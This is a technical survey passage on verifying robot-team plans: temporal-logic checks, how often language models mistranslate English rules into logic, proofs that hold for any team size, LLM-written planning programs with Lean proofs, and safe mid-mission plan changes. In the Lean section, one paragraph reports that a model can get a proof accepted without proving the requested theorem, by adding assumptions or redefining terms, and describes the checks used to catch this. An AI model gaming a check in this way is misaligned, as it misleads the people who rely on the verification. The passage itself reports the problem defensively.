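The checks use signal temporal logic, which can give a score as well as a yes or no. If the robot must stay half a metre from an obstacle and its closest approach is 0.7 metres, the score is 0.2. At 0.4 metres the score is −0.1, and the negative sign means the motion breaks the rule. The checker evaluates the path only at sampled moments, so the samples must be close together to avoid missing a violation between them. The driving program has to pass a library of simulated cases, but passing them doesn't prove that it will always follow the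 rules.

This method succeeded on 84 to 92 per cent of instructions in three simulated settings with GPT-4o as the language model, and on 95 to 98 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An older system, AutoTAMP, succeeded on 50 to 61 per cent with GPT-4o.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two levels. VAL checks the list of actions, and a second check compares the planned path with a motion rule that the program learned from recordings of people steering a robot along pavements. One of the rule's 17 clauses requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres at all times.

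The system was tested on five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 walking people. One mission had a collision, when the densest group of people left the robot no acceptable new path in the time available. In two of the other four, the robot came closer than 0.48 metres to somebody. A check before the robot sets off can only use a prediction of where people will be, and refusing a path doesn't guarantee safety if people can walk into a stationary robot.

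On a real robot in an office, a simpler distance monitor triggered the changes of plan. Reissuing the navigation command took a median of 0.22 seconds, but getting a new valid plan from the language model took 18 seconds. A robot near people therefore needs a way to react quickly without waiting for the planner.

### How often the translation from English fails

If a formula doesn't match what the operator meant, even a perfect search can pass an unsafe plan. In the comparison with AutoTAMP, AutoTAMP had to translate each instruction into logic itself, and Li and Zhao traced most of its failures to translation errors. Their own system received formulas that people had already checked, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

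Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, measured how often language models make errors in this translation. They took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times, which gave 450 formulas. About a quarter were wrong. First-try accuracy ranged from 63 per cent (GPT 5-mini) to 83 per cent (GPT 5.2). If errors were independent, even the best model would translate a set of four rules entirely correctly less than half the time.

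The length of a requirement was a poor guide to how hard it was to translate. One of the hardest allowed manual override except under two conditions, and only 17 per cent of its translations were correct. A typical wrong translation allowed override when neither condition held but left out the prohibition, so a system that also allowed override under those conditions would pass. Another hard requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk, while everyone else may only listen. Many translations covered the talker or the listeners but not both.

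Rules for robot teams often include exceptions, which can be lost when the rules are translated into logical formulas. For example, "a robot may enter the aisle except when another is inside" could easily become "if the aisle is empty, a robot may enter". A plan that lets two robots in at once would satisfy that formula, because it doesn't forbid entering an occupied aisle.

Translating a whole planning problem is harder still. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 per cent of translations into PDDL, a standard notation for such problems, had the right meaning.

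The English instructions are often ambiguous. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (*NeuroSTAR*, 2026) examined four benchmarks for translation into logic and found instructions of the form "first go to X, then go to Y". Such an instruction may mean that the robot must not visit Y before X, or only that it must visit Y at some point after X. The answer keys consistently used the second, looser reading. In the gear and pin example, this reading would allow the gear to move first, as long as it moved again after the pin.

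Saha and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two readings differ, about 31 per cent of the pairs in the two affected benchmarks. The same models, given the same kind of prompt, then scored 93 per cent instead of 86 on one benchmark and 97 per cent instead of 77 on the other, because much of the apparent error had been a disagreement about what the English meant.

### Expert review, repeated attempts and templates

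Lim and colleagues rely on a domain expert to catch bad formulas, and say this will not scale to factories where the rules change often. Experts also make mistakes, and some of the answers people had prepared for the benchmarks were wrong or trivially true.

Reviewers can judge example runs more easily than a formula. Saha and colleagues used such runs to check formulas translated from sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words each. For each of 106 translated sections, reviewers looked at one of the shortest runs that the formula rejects and decided whether it broke the law. The run broke the law in 89 cases.

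This test can reveal a formula that forbids too much, but it misses one that forbids too little. For example, the faulty aisle rule forbids only simultaneous entry. The shortest run that breaks it has both robots entering together, which any reviewer would agree is a violation. The fault appears only in runs that the formula accepts, where one robot joins the other a step later. So a reviewer also needs to see accepted runs, especially those that come close to a violation.

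The farm-robot system in *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) uses one copy of Claude to write the mission plan and a separate copy to write a formula for checking it. GPT-5, in place of a human reviewer, then reads sample runs that the formula accepts and judges whether they match the farmer's request. If they do, the model checker SPIN checks the plan against the formula. The two copies of Claude share only the number of tasks each has found, because sharing more made their errors less independent.

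The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, five at each of 14 missions. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved 10 of them without help. Most of the failures came from missions with vague wording, such as "low" in place of a temperature.

The formulas describe what the farmer asked for, which may be unsafe. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field about 285 feet long. The models had the field's dimensions, but Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that commands like this one could still send the robot outside the field. They conclude that some constraints should apply to every mission, whatever the farmer requests. Their logic also leaves out "always", because every mission is meant to finish. A mutual exclusion rule would have to be written as "not both inside until the mission is over", which doesn't cover the time afterwards.

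Generating several formulas helps if a person or program can pick out the right one. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the chance that at least one of five formulas was right ranged from 87 to 93 per cent, but somebody who knows temporal logic may have to choose it. Saha and colleagues automate the choice by generating four formulas, converting them to automata and computing the runs that some formulas accept and others reject. A language model judges whether the English allows each run, and the generators revise their output until the formulas agree. This method reached 96 and 100 per cent accuracy on the two benchmarks without ambiguous pairs, about three points above a single attempt. It can't catch an error that all four formulas share, because that error produces no disagreement to examine.

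Templates limit the mistakes a model can make. With the form that Lim and colleagues use, the model mainly has to choose the right type of rule and the right events. Saha and colleagues reached 100 per cent on a benchmark whose sentences all come from eight fixed patterns, which supports this approach. Newcomb and Ochoa mention FRET, an established tool that accepts requirements only in a restricted form of English. The drawback is that engineers must learn the restricted language and recognise when a rule doesn't fit it.

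Learning the rules from recordings avoids English, but the results so far are weaker. The motion rule learned by Nukapotula and colleagues flagged only 52 per cent of 1,696 simulated contacts between a robot and a person, and it raised an alarm in 22 per cent of the periods without contact.

### Do newer models narrow the gap?

Newer models are probably more accurate on short, clear sentences. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on the first try 73 per cent of the time and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81 per cent, though the newer model is also larger. Single attempts by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 averaged 93 and 97 per cent on the two benchmarks without ambiguous pairs. None of these tests used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the best current figures may be higher.

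The evidence is weaker for difficult rules. Both Gemini models solved 93 per cent of the requirements when given five tries, so the newer one needed fewer attempts but did not solve more. Only two of the six models produced a correct formula for the override rule, and only three did for the rule about who may talk. For the driving laws, four attempts with recent models agreed in meaning on only 25 per cent of the sections, compared with 87 per cent for a benchmark whose sentences average nine words.

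A better model also can't recover information that the English leaves out, such as whether "first" is strict, so it would have to request it. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a translator that requests help when it is too uncertain to meet a success rate set by the user. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) adds a test that either accepts a translation or withholds it, and bounds the rate at which wrong formulas pass.

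Such a bound applies to each formula, so a team with many rules needs a stricter bound. If 5 per cent of accepted formulas were wrong and the errors were independent, a set of four rules would be entirely correct about 81 per cent of the time, and a set of 20 about 36 per cent of the time.

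## Does a plan checked for two robots stay safe for any number?

The checks so far were all for a team of known size. A warehouse operator who expects to buy more robots would rather have a single rule, written for "robot i" instead of for A and B, and know that it is safe however many robots follow it. Planning researchers use the term "generalised plan" for a single rule or program meant for every team size, or for every problem of a given type. (Generalising a plan by widening one of its conditions is a separate idea.) A search can check such a rule for two robots, then three, then four, but the results cover only the sizes checked.

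### A rule that works for two robots and fails for three

In the original aisle plans, robot B may enter only if A is OUTSIDE. The obvious way to extend this to more robots is to have each one give way to the robot numbered just before it. Robot i may go from WAITING to INSIDE if nobody is INSIDE and robot i − 1 is OUTSIDE. Robot 1 has no robot before it, so it needs only the first condition.

For two robots, this rule gives exactly the original plans, and the search of eight joint states has already shown that they are safe. Three robots can collide in two steps:

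(OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE) → (WAITING, OUTSIDE, WAITING) → (INSIDE, OUTSIDE, INSIDE).

Robots 1 and 3 are WAITING while robot 2 is OUTSIDE. Robot 1 may enter because nobody is INSIDE. Robot 3 may enter too, because robot 2 is OUTSIDE and robot 3's rule doesn't require it to check whether robot 1 is WAITING. A team of two doesn't have this problem because its robots are neighbours.

Testing a few more team sizes wouldn't help much. Suppose each robot gives way to the ten robots before it instead of just one. Two robots can then enter together only if their numbers are at least 11 apart. Teams of up to 11 robots are safe, so checking all of them would reveal no problem, but in a team of 12, robots 1 and 12 can collide. Replacing ten with a larger number can make the first failure occur at as large a team size as we like. The same question applies to the formula that Ding and Shang used to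 approve a whole family of designs, since they confirmed it in a model with only two groups of threads.

The repair makes each robot give way to all the robots before it. Robot i may enter if nobody is INSIDE and robots 1 to i − 1 are all OUTSIDE. We can prove this rule safe for every team size by induction over the steps of a run.

At the start, no robot is INSIDE. Suppose that at most one robot is INSIDE when a step begins. If one is, no other robot may enter, so there is still at most one afterwards. If none is, suppose that robot i and a higher-numbered robot j both enter during the step. Robot i must have been WAITING, since a robot can enter only from that state. But robot j may enter only if robot i is OUTSIDE. So they can't both enter, and at most one robot is INSIDE when the step ends.

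The proof does not depend on the number of robots, so it covers a team of two thousand as well as a team of two. Programs can sometimes find such proofs, as IC3Syn did for distributed protocols.

Other properties can still fail as the team grows. In the two-robot team, a WAITING robot 2 eventually gets in, assuming strong fairness. Robot 3 has no such assurance under the repaired rule. While it waits, robots 1 and 2 can repeat these four pairs of positions forever:

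(INSIDE, WAITING) → (OUTSIDE, WAITING) → (WAITING, INSIDE) → (WAITING, OUTSIDE).

With a team of two, this loop was ideal because both robots get their work done. But one of those two is always WAITING or INSIDE, so robot 3 never has permission to enter, and the fairness assumption doesn't help. The team as a whole still can't jam, because whenever the aisle is empty, the lowest-numbered WAITING robot may go in.

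### What it costs to search bigger teams

Without the proof, the warehouse would have to search each team size separately. A team of n robots has 3ⁿ joint states, but a search visits only the reachable ones. Under the repaired rule, these are the 2ⁿ + n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ states with at most one robot INSIDE.

| Robots | Joint states | Reachable under the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 |
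| 10 | 59,049 | 6,144 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 11.5 million |
| 40 | about 12 billion billion | about 23 trillion |

A computer could store every reachable state of the 20-robot team, but probably not of the 40-robot team, and real robots have far more than three states each. Kouvaros (2015), in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, considers this growth in the number of states a particular problem for systems whose designers don't know how many components there will be. They can't pick one size to search, and searching one size doesn't show whether larger systems are safe.

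### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it is safe at all team sizes, even if the team at each size is finite and easy to check.

One way to see why is to build a computer out of robots. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape divided into cells. Each robot holds one cell, and the robots carry out the machine's steps by passing messages to their neighbours. If the machine needs more cells than there are robots, the team stops permanently. If the machine finishes its calculation, robots 1 and 2 drive into the aisle together.

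A search can check any one of these teams, because each has finitely many states. But some team size is unsafe exactly when the machine eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every machine. Testing the sizes in order will find a collision if any size has one. Otherwise the testing goes on forever, because passing at every size tried so far doesn't prove that larger teams are safe.

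The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but it is still possible to prove a particular rule safe, as was done by induction for the aisle, or to find a method for a restricted class of systems.

### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a team size such that if every team up to that size obeys the rule, every larger team does too. Checking a few small teams is then enough to show whether teams of every size obey the rule.

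The repaired aisle rule has a cutoff of two for mutual exclusion. Suppose a larger team had a run that put two robots INSIDE together. We can delete all the other robots from that run and renumber these two as 1 and 2, in the same order. The remaining moves are still legal, because the entry rule only requires other robots to be out of the way, so deleting them cannot break it. The result is a collision in a team of two, which the search has already ruled out.

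The argument fails for the first rule, where each robot gives way only to its neighbour. In the three-robot collision, deleting robot 2 makes robot 1 the neighbour of robot 3. Robot 1 is WAITING, so robot 3 may no longer enter and the collision no longer happens.

The two rules are identical for a team of two, so the search returns the same eight states for both. That result establishes safety at every team size for the repaired rule, because an argument connects large teams to small ones. The other rule has no such argument, so the result establishes nothing beyond two robots. A cutoff also applies only to a particular property. Two robots are enough to check mutual exclusion under the repaired rule, but not to check that every WAITING robot gets in, which first fails with robot 3.

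Finding a cutoff separately for each plan would be slow, so researchers look for classes in which every system has a cutoff. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) defined such a class for agents that mostly act in turn. They added their technique to MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems, and demonstrated it on a robotic example. In *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (2016), they gave cutoff procedures for three classes, which differ in how the agents interact with one another and with their environment.

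The drawback of a cutoff method is that it has to suit the class of system, as *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) points out. According to the paper, no cutoffs were known for the puzzles it set out to verify, which involve any number of players reasoning about what the others know. It uses regular model checking instead, which treats a joint state as a word. For example, OWO means that robots 1 and 3 are OUTSIDE and robot 2 is WAITING. A single small automaton can then recognise all safe words of any length. For the aisle, it only has to reject words with more than one I.

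### Symmetry, abstraction and guarantees

If the robots are interchangeable, a checker can ignore which robot is where and record only how many are in each position. Twenty robots can occupy three positions in 231 such combinations, compared with 3.5 billion joint states when each robot is tracked separately. This works for the aisle with a single key, as long as any WAITING robot may take the key, but not for the numbered aisle rule, because robot 1 has priority over everyone else. Symmetry makes each search much smaller, but by itself it handles only one team size at a time.

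Abstraction can make the check independent of team size. The checker could record only whether each position holds no robots, one robot or several, instead of exact counts. Three positions then give at most 27 abstract states, whether the team has 3 robots or 3,000. An abstraction is sound if it includes every move that a real team could make. If no run of a sound abstraction reaches a collision, no real run does either.

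The abstraction may also include moves that no real team could make, which cause false alarms. If it omits the robots' numbers, for example, it doesn't show which of several WAITING robots has priority. To be sound, a simple version would let any of them enter, and the checker would report a collision that the repaired rule prevents. The designer has to add the fact that only the lowest-numbered WAITING robot may enter. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) combines abstraction with methods for unknown team sizes to handle agents whose variables, such as a battery reading or a position, have no fixed limit.

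*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists abstraction, cutoffs and well-structured systems among the established ways to make the any-size question decidable. In a well-structured system, roughly speaking, adding robots never takes away a move, so a backward search from the collisions always finishes. The aisle isn't well structured, because an extra robot that is INSIDE keeps the others out. The aisle's cutoff relied on the opposite property, that removing robots never takes away a move.

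Compositional reasoning checks each robot's plan separately, against a guarantee for that robot, and the safety of the team follows from the guarantees. For the aisle with one key, each robot's guarantee could be that it enters only with the key, keeps the key while INSIDE and never copies it. If every robot does this, any robot INSIDE holds the only key. A team of 20 needs 20 small checks instead of one very large search, and a 21st robot needs one more check. The robots can also have completely different plans, which symmetry doesn't allow.

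Guarantees also record what the robots rely on. If A's plan had come with the guarantee "never enter without queueing first", the person who gave A its shortcut into the aisle would have known to check B's rule too. But somebody has to think of the right guarantees, and a missing one can invalidate the safety argument for the whole team.

### Plans with loops

The planning literature usually deals with one agent and problems of different sizes, such as delivering any number of crates. A plan that covers every size needs a loop: while crates remain, load one, deliver it and come back. Such a plan is normally called correct if every action is possible when its turn comes and the plan reaches the goal.

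*Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) states that a policy solves every problem in a class, even an infinite one, if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic throughout the class. "Closed" means that the policy always supplies a next move until it reaches the goal, and "acyclic" means that it never returns to an earlier state. "Safe" means only that it never reaches a state from which the goal is impossible, which is narrower than the word's meaning elsewhere.

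Establishing these conditions for an unlimited number of problems is hard, so Levesque (2005), in *Planning with Loops*, separated writing a plan from verifying it. His planner, KPLANNER, solves small versions of a problem, looks for a repeating pattern and turns it into a loop. The user chooses one quantity that may vary, such as the number of crates, and a range for it. KPLANNER guarantees the plan only within that range, so a plan for 1 to 20 crates may well work for 21, but this is unproven. For problems in which, broadly, only one quantity is unlimited, Hu and Levesque (2011), in *A Correctness Result for Reasoning About One-Dimensional Planning Problems*, later proved that a finite check, much like a cutoff, is enough to show that a plan is correct for every value of that quantity. They also built a planner that produces provably correct plans for such problems.

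*A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2010) uses abstraction to obtain proofs for a wider class. Its program, Aranda-Learn, starts from a plan for one particular problem, such as a truck delivering five crates to two places. It replays this plan on an abstract state in which all the crates still at the dock become a single entry. If the same abstract state recurs, the actions in between may form a loop. The program works out how each pass through the loop changes the number of crates at the dock. If every pass removes one, the loop must end, and the program can calculate which starting numbers lead to the goal.

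The method took 70 seconds to find a plan for the delivery problem and prove that it works for three or more crates and at least two places. Seven of the eight test cases came with conditions that guarantee success. In the eighth, which involved sensing a block's colour, the conditions were necessary but not sufficient. Srivastava and colleagues note that no such method can work for all plans with loops and branches, because these plans are nearly as expressive as computer programs.

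Small cases can mislead in this direction too. The plans failed only on some small problems and worked on every problem above a certain size. Someone who tried the delivery plan on one or two crates would have rejected it, even though it works for any larger number.

### Programs that language models write for a whole domain

A planning domain is a set of rules that many problems share. In the Spanner domain, for example, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up single-use spanners on the way and uses them to tighten the loose nuts at the gate. A program for the domain should take any such problem, with any path length and number of nuts, and return a list of actions that solves it.

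In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write ten such programs in Python for each of seven domains, with up to four rounds of automatic debugging on small problems. They then tested each program on 30 new and usually larger problems, but did not prove any of the programs correct. The programs solved all the problems in one domain and 90 per cent in two others, but only 10 per cent in Spanner, where GPT-4 often assumed that the man could walk back.

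Results on small problems were a good guide to results on new ones, though. Nearly every program either solved all its training problems and then all 30 new ones, or failed on both sets. The structure of the programs probably explains this. Most of those that later researchers analysed loop over the goals and handle each in the same way, so a larger problem only means more repetitions. The aisle rule failed because robots acted at the same time and got in each other's way, which doesn't happen when a loop handles one crate after another.

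Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had a language model write and debug a strategy in pseudocode before writing any Python. They tested this approach on 17 domains with 25 to 275 problems each, and their best configuration solved 82 per cent on average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, at least one program solved every test problem in 14 of the domains, including Spanner. The researchers then analysed these programs by hand and concluded that they solve every problem, of any size, that the benchmarks' generators can produce.

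Outside that set, some of the programs fail for trivial reasons. The GPT-4o programs for a ferry that carries one car at a time fail if the ferry starts with a car on board. Its programs for a domain about lifts use a floor's name to identify its building, so renaming the floors would break them. A test set drawn from the same generator would never reveal these failures.

Researchers also disagree about how much a generalised plan has to cover. *GenePlan* (2026), which uses language models to evolve planning programs, defines the task as a finite set of problems, so a program can meet the definition without working on any others. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) aims for policies that work on whole classes of problems, and calculates a finite limit on how many different problems its method needs to construct such a policy. But the limit grows exponentially,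 so it is more useful in theory than in practice.

The strongest results so far are machine-checked proofs. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write a planning program and its proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorem states that for every problem that meets certain conditions, the program returns a list of actions that can be carried out in order and that reach the goal. A separate program translates the domain into Lean, and Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof.

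They obtained proofs for 12 of 13 domains. Each took between 9 and 54 minutes, including the time to write the program. Seven domains were simple enough for the model to write the whole proof and then correct it. For the other five, it sketched the proof first, then completed it piece by piece. In the Spanner domain, the proof alone took 36 exchanges with the model. In the 13th domain, Transport, the program solved every test problem, but the model couldn't prove it correct.

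A model can also get a proof accepted without proving the requested theorem, for instance by adding an assumption that makes the theorem easier or by redefining one of its terms. Stein and colleagues therefore check that the final theorem is word for word the one they asked for, that it uses only Lean's standard axioms, and that it passes again when Lean rebuilds everything from scratch.

People still write the conditions that a problem must meet for the proof to apply. For Spanner, these include that the path has no loops, that every nut starts loose and that there are at least as many spanners as nuts. If a spanner goes missing and leaves fewer spanners than nuts, the proof does not cover what the program will do.

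Proofs of this kind would also need a different model to cover the aisle, because the program returns a single list of actions that happen one after another. If the robots moved one at a time, the faulty neighbour rule would be safe for a team of any size, as would the wider rule and the shortcut. A correct proof could therefore show that the neighbour rule is safe in this model for every number of robots, even though robots 1 and 3 could collide in a warehouse where they move at the same time.

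## What can go wrong when a team changes its plan or loses a robot during a mission?

The checks described so far assume that every robot follows the joint plan that passed. This assumption can fail during a mission if a new plan reaches one robot before another, a robot breaks down, or an action no longer has the effect specified in the model.

### Two safe plans with an unsafe changeover

In the original aisle plans, A has priority when both robots are WAITING. Suppose B starts carrying urgent orders, so the warehouse manager swaps the two entry rules. Now A may enter only if B is OUTSIDE, and B may enter if A is not INSIDE. The new plans are the old ones with A and B exchanged, so they pass the same check. But unless both robots switch at the same moment, one will run its new plan for some time while the other still runs its old one.

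| A's plan | B's plan | What can happen when both are WAITING |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | A may enter |
| new | new | B may enter |
| old | new | both may enter, and they collide |
| new | old | neither may enter |

B's new rule is the same wider rule that caused a collision earlier. It is safe only if A has its new rule too.

A should therefore switch first and confirm the switch before B switches. Until B switches, the robots may get stuck at the entrance, but B can enter as soon as it has its new plan. If B's update never arrives, the team may stop working, but the robots won't crash.

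This order works because A's edit only narrows a condition, which by Gordon's theorems can't break mutual exclusion. By the time B's edit widens a condition, A's stricter rule is already in force. When each robot's edit narrows some conditions and widens others, there may be no safe order.

The alternative is to verify the mixed plans too. Ten robots switching in any order can produce 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 mixtures, but a fixed order leaves only nine. A checker can also treat the switch as a move. Each robot's plan then contains both versions, with one-way moves from the old to the new, and a single search covers every mixture and every moment at which a robot might switch. This makes the search bigger, since each aisle robot has six states instead of three and the joint plan has 36 instead of nine.

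### Switching at the same moment

If all the robots switch at the same time, no mixtures arise. To do this, they need a common clock and must all have received the update. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) describes a system that sends the same restricted zones to two robots and uses timers to start and end temporary restrictions. Its physical robots share a system clock.

Even a perfectly timed switch can be unsafe. Suppose the team changes from the original aisle plans to the single-key plans, in which a robot may enter only if it holds the key. Both sets of plans are safe when run from the start. But if A is INSIDE at the switch, it has no key, because the old plan didn't require one. The key is still on its hook, so B can take it and drive in while A is there.

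The inductive invariant of the key plans is that every robot INSIDE holds the key, but the old plans can leave the team in a state where this is false. So before switching, the team should test whether its current state satisfies the new plan's invariant. The test evaluates one formula and requires no search. If it fails, the team can wait until the aisle is empty, or somebody can hand A the key.

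Swapping priorities doesn't have this problem. "At most one robot is INSIDE" is an inductive invariant of both the old and the new plans, so a simultaneous switch is safe at any moment.

### A controller for the changeover

A team may also need to do some work between the two plans, such as fetching the key. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) treats the changeover as a planning problem for a single drone. In its opening example, a drone is patrolling at high altitude when a person goes missing nearby. The new mission is to search for a red jacket from low altitude, with new image-processing software. The drone mustn't load the software while the camera is in use, and must point the camera down before the search begins.

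Their program constructs a controller that takes over from the old one and decides when three events happen: the old rules stop applying, the software is reconfigured, and the new rules start applying. The old safety rules hold until the first event and the new rules hold from the last. All three events must eventually happen. An engineer can add further requirements, and the standard one is

□(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted),

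which means that the drone is never without at least one of the two sets of rules.

The new controller can arrive at any point in the old mission, because the drone keeps flying while people write the new one. The controller has to work from every state that the old mission can reach. In a delivery example with a minimum-weight rule, the controller delays the change if it arrives between two stops.

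Response properties are harder to carry over. If the old mission required the drone to eventually deliver every available package, and this had to stay true until the changeover, the drone could never abandon a delivery. Zudaire and colleagues therefore drop the old response properties as soon as the new controller takes over, unless the engineer asks to keep them. This is sensible for an urgent search, but somebody should decide what happens to a package already on board.

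### Waiting until no robot is mid-task

A team can avoid many of these complications by changing its plan only when the affected robots are idle and in a consistent state. Kramer and Magee called this quiescence. A part of a system is quiescent if it is not involved in a transaction, whether its own or another part's, it will not start one, and no other part will start one that needs it. An aisle robot that stays OUTSIDE until the changeover ends would be quiescent, but a WAITING robot would not, because it has already begun the transaction of getting through the aisle.

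*Assured Mission Adaptation of Multi-Robot Systems* (Romeiro de Moraes, 2025) applies this idea to robot teams in a framework called AMAR. Each robot involved in a change must be passive, meaning it is not doing a task, holds no exclusive resource that the change concerns, and has its motors off or in a safe position. Its state must also meet the preconditions for the change.

The main example is a hospital robot that carries a refrigerated sample from a nurse to a laboratory. Halfway there, its wheels fail, and a second robot has to take over. But a safety rule allows the first robot's drawer to open only at the nurse's station or in the laboratory, so obeying it would leave the sample stuck in the corridor.

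AMAR resolves the conflict by dividing a mission into three modes. In nominal mode, the ordinary rules apply. When something goes wrong, the team enters quiescing mode, and a program called the orchestrator signals the affected robots to freeze. Monitors then check that the robots have frozen before a deadline. If they have, the team enters adapting mode and makes the change. Otherwise, the orchestrator reports a violation and aborts the change. During the change, a looser rule also lets the drawer open for a transfer between robots. Other rules hold in every mode, such as the rule that the drawer must close within a minute to keep the sample cold.

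Engineers write all these rules before the mission in FRET's restricted English. FRET then checks, for each mode, whether some controller could satisfy the rules whatever the environment does. This means FRET checks the looser drawer rule in advance, so the team doesn't have to invent an exception during the mission.

Romeiro de Moraes simulated 50 missions with AMAR and 50 with a baseline that had no freezing step. In half of each set, the robot failed before collecting the sample, and both methods succeeded in all of these missions. In the other half, AMAR succeeded in 21 of 25 missions and the baseline in none. AMAR's four failures all came from changes that took longer than ten minutes.

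The scoring explains much of this gap. The baseline failed because it opened the drawer in the corridor, which AMAR's looser rule permits. The experiment is good evidence that a team needs an agreed exception for the handover, but weaker evidence that freezing the robots made the handover physically safer. The formal rule for passivity in the hospital example also specifies only where the sample must go after a transfer. It doesn't require the robots to have stopped moving, so AMAR's record of no quiescence violations is weaker evidence than it appears that they had stopped.

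A separate test replayed 1,100 recordings of robot signals to the monitors, 1,000 with a violation and 100 without. The monitors caught 773 of the violations, but missed 95 of the 400 that broke the two quiescence rules. They also raised false alarms on 17 of the 100 clean recordings, all about the deadline for reaching the laboratory. Romeiro de Moraes attributes many of the errors to timing, since the monitors sampled the signals only twice a second and could miss a brief one. A team that relies on such monitors could start a change before it is ready.

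Quiescence also slows the team down, because robots that could be working have to stop. A robot that has broken down in the aisle still occupies it, so the robot may never become quiescent without help.

### Events that nobody can forbid

Breakdowns are the standard example of an uncontrollable event in supervisory control, a branch of control theory. The theory divides a system's events into controllable ones, such as a command to enter the aisle, and uncontrollable ones, such as a motor failure. A program called a supervisor monitors both kinds. As *Directed Controller Synthesis of Discrete Event Systems* (2016) explains, it works toward its goal by disabling some of the controllable events, but it cannot disable the uncontrollable ones.

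A supervisor therefore has to act before the last moment. Suppose A waits on a slope at the mouth of the aisle, and its brake may fail and let it roll in. If B is INSIDE when this happens, the robots collide, and no command can prevent it. So the supervisor must treat (WAITING, INSIDE) as unsafe, although it is not itself a collision, and stop A from going to the mouth of the aisle while B is INSIDE or about to enter.

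In general, the designer works backwards from the forbidden states, marking every state from which uncontrollable events alone could lead to one. The supervisor then disables the controllable moves into marked states. If the starting state is marked, no supervisor can enforce the rule, and somebody has to change the machinery, perhaps by moving A's waiting place to level ground.

The restriction can be narrow. In an example from *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017), an uncontrollable move leads from one location to a forbidden one only when two variables have certain values. The algorithm finds these values and adds conditions to the earlier moves, so the system can still visit the first location when the dangerous move is impossible. Similarly, A could be allowed to wait on the slope while B is INSIDE if somebody has put a block under A's wheels.

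A breakdown may also add new rules, such as a ban on driving near the stalled robot. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) handles rules that change while a system is running. Its method computes a controller for each basic rule before deployment. At each step, it combines the controllers for the current rules and allows only commands that are safe under all of them. This is significantly faster than computing a new controller each time. However, the combination may contain dead ends. For example, if one rule closes a robot's left exit and another closes its right exit, the robot can obey either rule alone but not both.

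### Losing a robot, and getting it back

A supervisor designed for four robots may not suit the team after it loses one. *Reconfigurable robot teams* (Gordon-Spears and Kiriakidis, 2004) addresses this problem for teams on land, in the air or under water whose members may go offline. (Gordon-Spears is the Gordon of the earlier theorems.) The supervisor directs the team using only controllable events, but its structure adapts to uncontrollable ones. When a robot goes offline, a method based on learning and verification restores the supervision and the assurance about the team's behaviour.

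Losing a robot can stop work in the aisle even under the rule that is safe for any number of robots. That rule lets robot i enter if nobody is INSIDE and all lower-numbered robots are OUTSIDE. If robot 1 loses power while WAITING, mutual exclusion still holds, but no other robot can ever enter.

The team can repair its plan by dropping robot 1 from the other robots' rules, so that robot 2 may enter whenever nobody is INSIDE. This is safe while robot 1 has no power. But if somebody restarts robot 1 with its old plan, it too may enter whenever nobody is INSIDE, and the two can go in together. A robot's return is therefore another changeover, and the robot should stay put until it has the current plan and the team has checked that it can rejoin.

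The repair is worse if robot 1 has stopped INSIDE. Dropping robot 1 from the rules makes the aisle count as empty, so the next robot drives into the aisle. The team should remove a lost robot from the list of workers but keep the robot's body on the map.

A robot with a broken radio is even harder to handle, because it may be moving normally while the others can't tell where it is. If it last reported that it was WAITING, it may since have gone INSIDE, so the others have to assume that it has until a sensor or a person confirms where it is.

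For some tasks, a team can cope with losing a robot without a new plan. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Spears describes swarms in which robots behave as if physical forces acted between them. When something disturbs the formation, the robots' ordinary reactions repair it with small local movements. Spears and colleagues demonstrated this approach in simulation and on real robots, for tasks such as covering an area evenly or finding the source of a chemical. The repaired formation may not be the best possible, but Spears argues that it doesn't need to be for many tasks.

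### When an action stops doing what its description says

A robot can also stay in service but lose some of its abilities. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, study a robot that patrols numbered waypoints. Each action's description lists its preconditions and expected effects. For example, "move from 0 to 1" requires the robot to be at waypoint 0 and should leave it at waypoint 1. If an obstacle appears on this route, the robot's avoidance system might take it to waypoint 3 instead.

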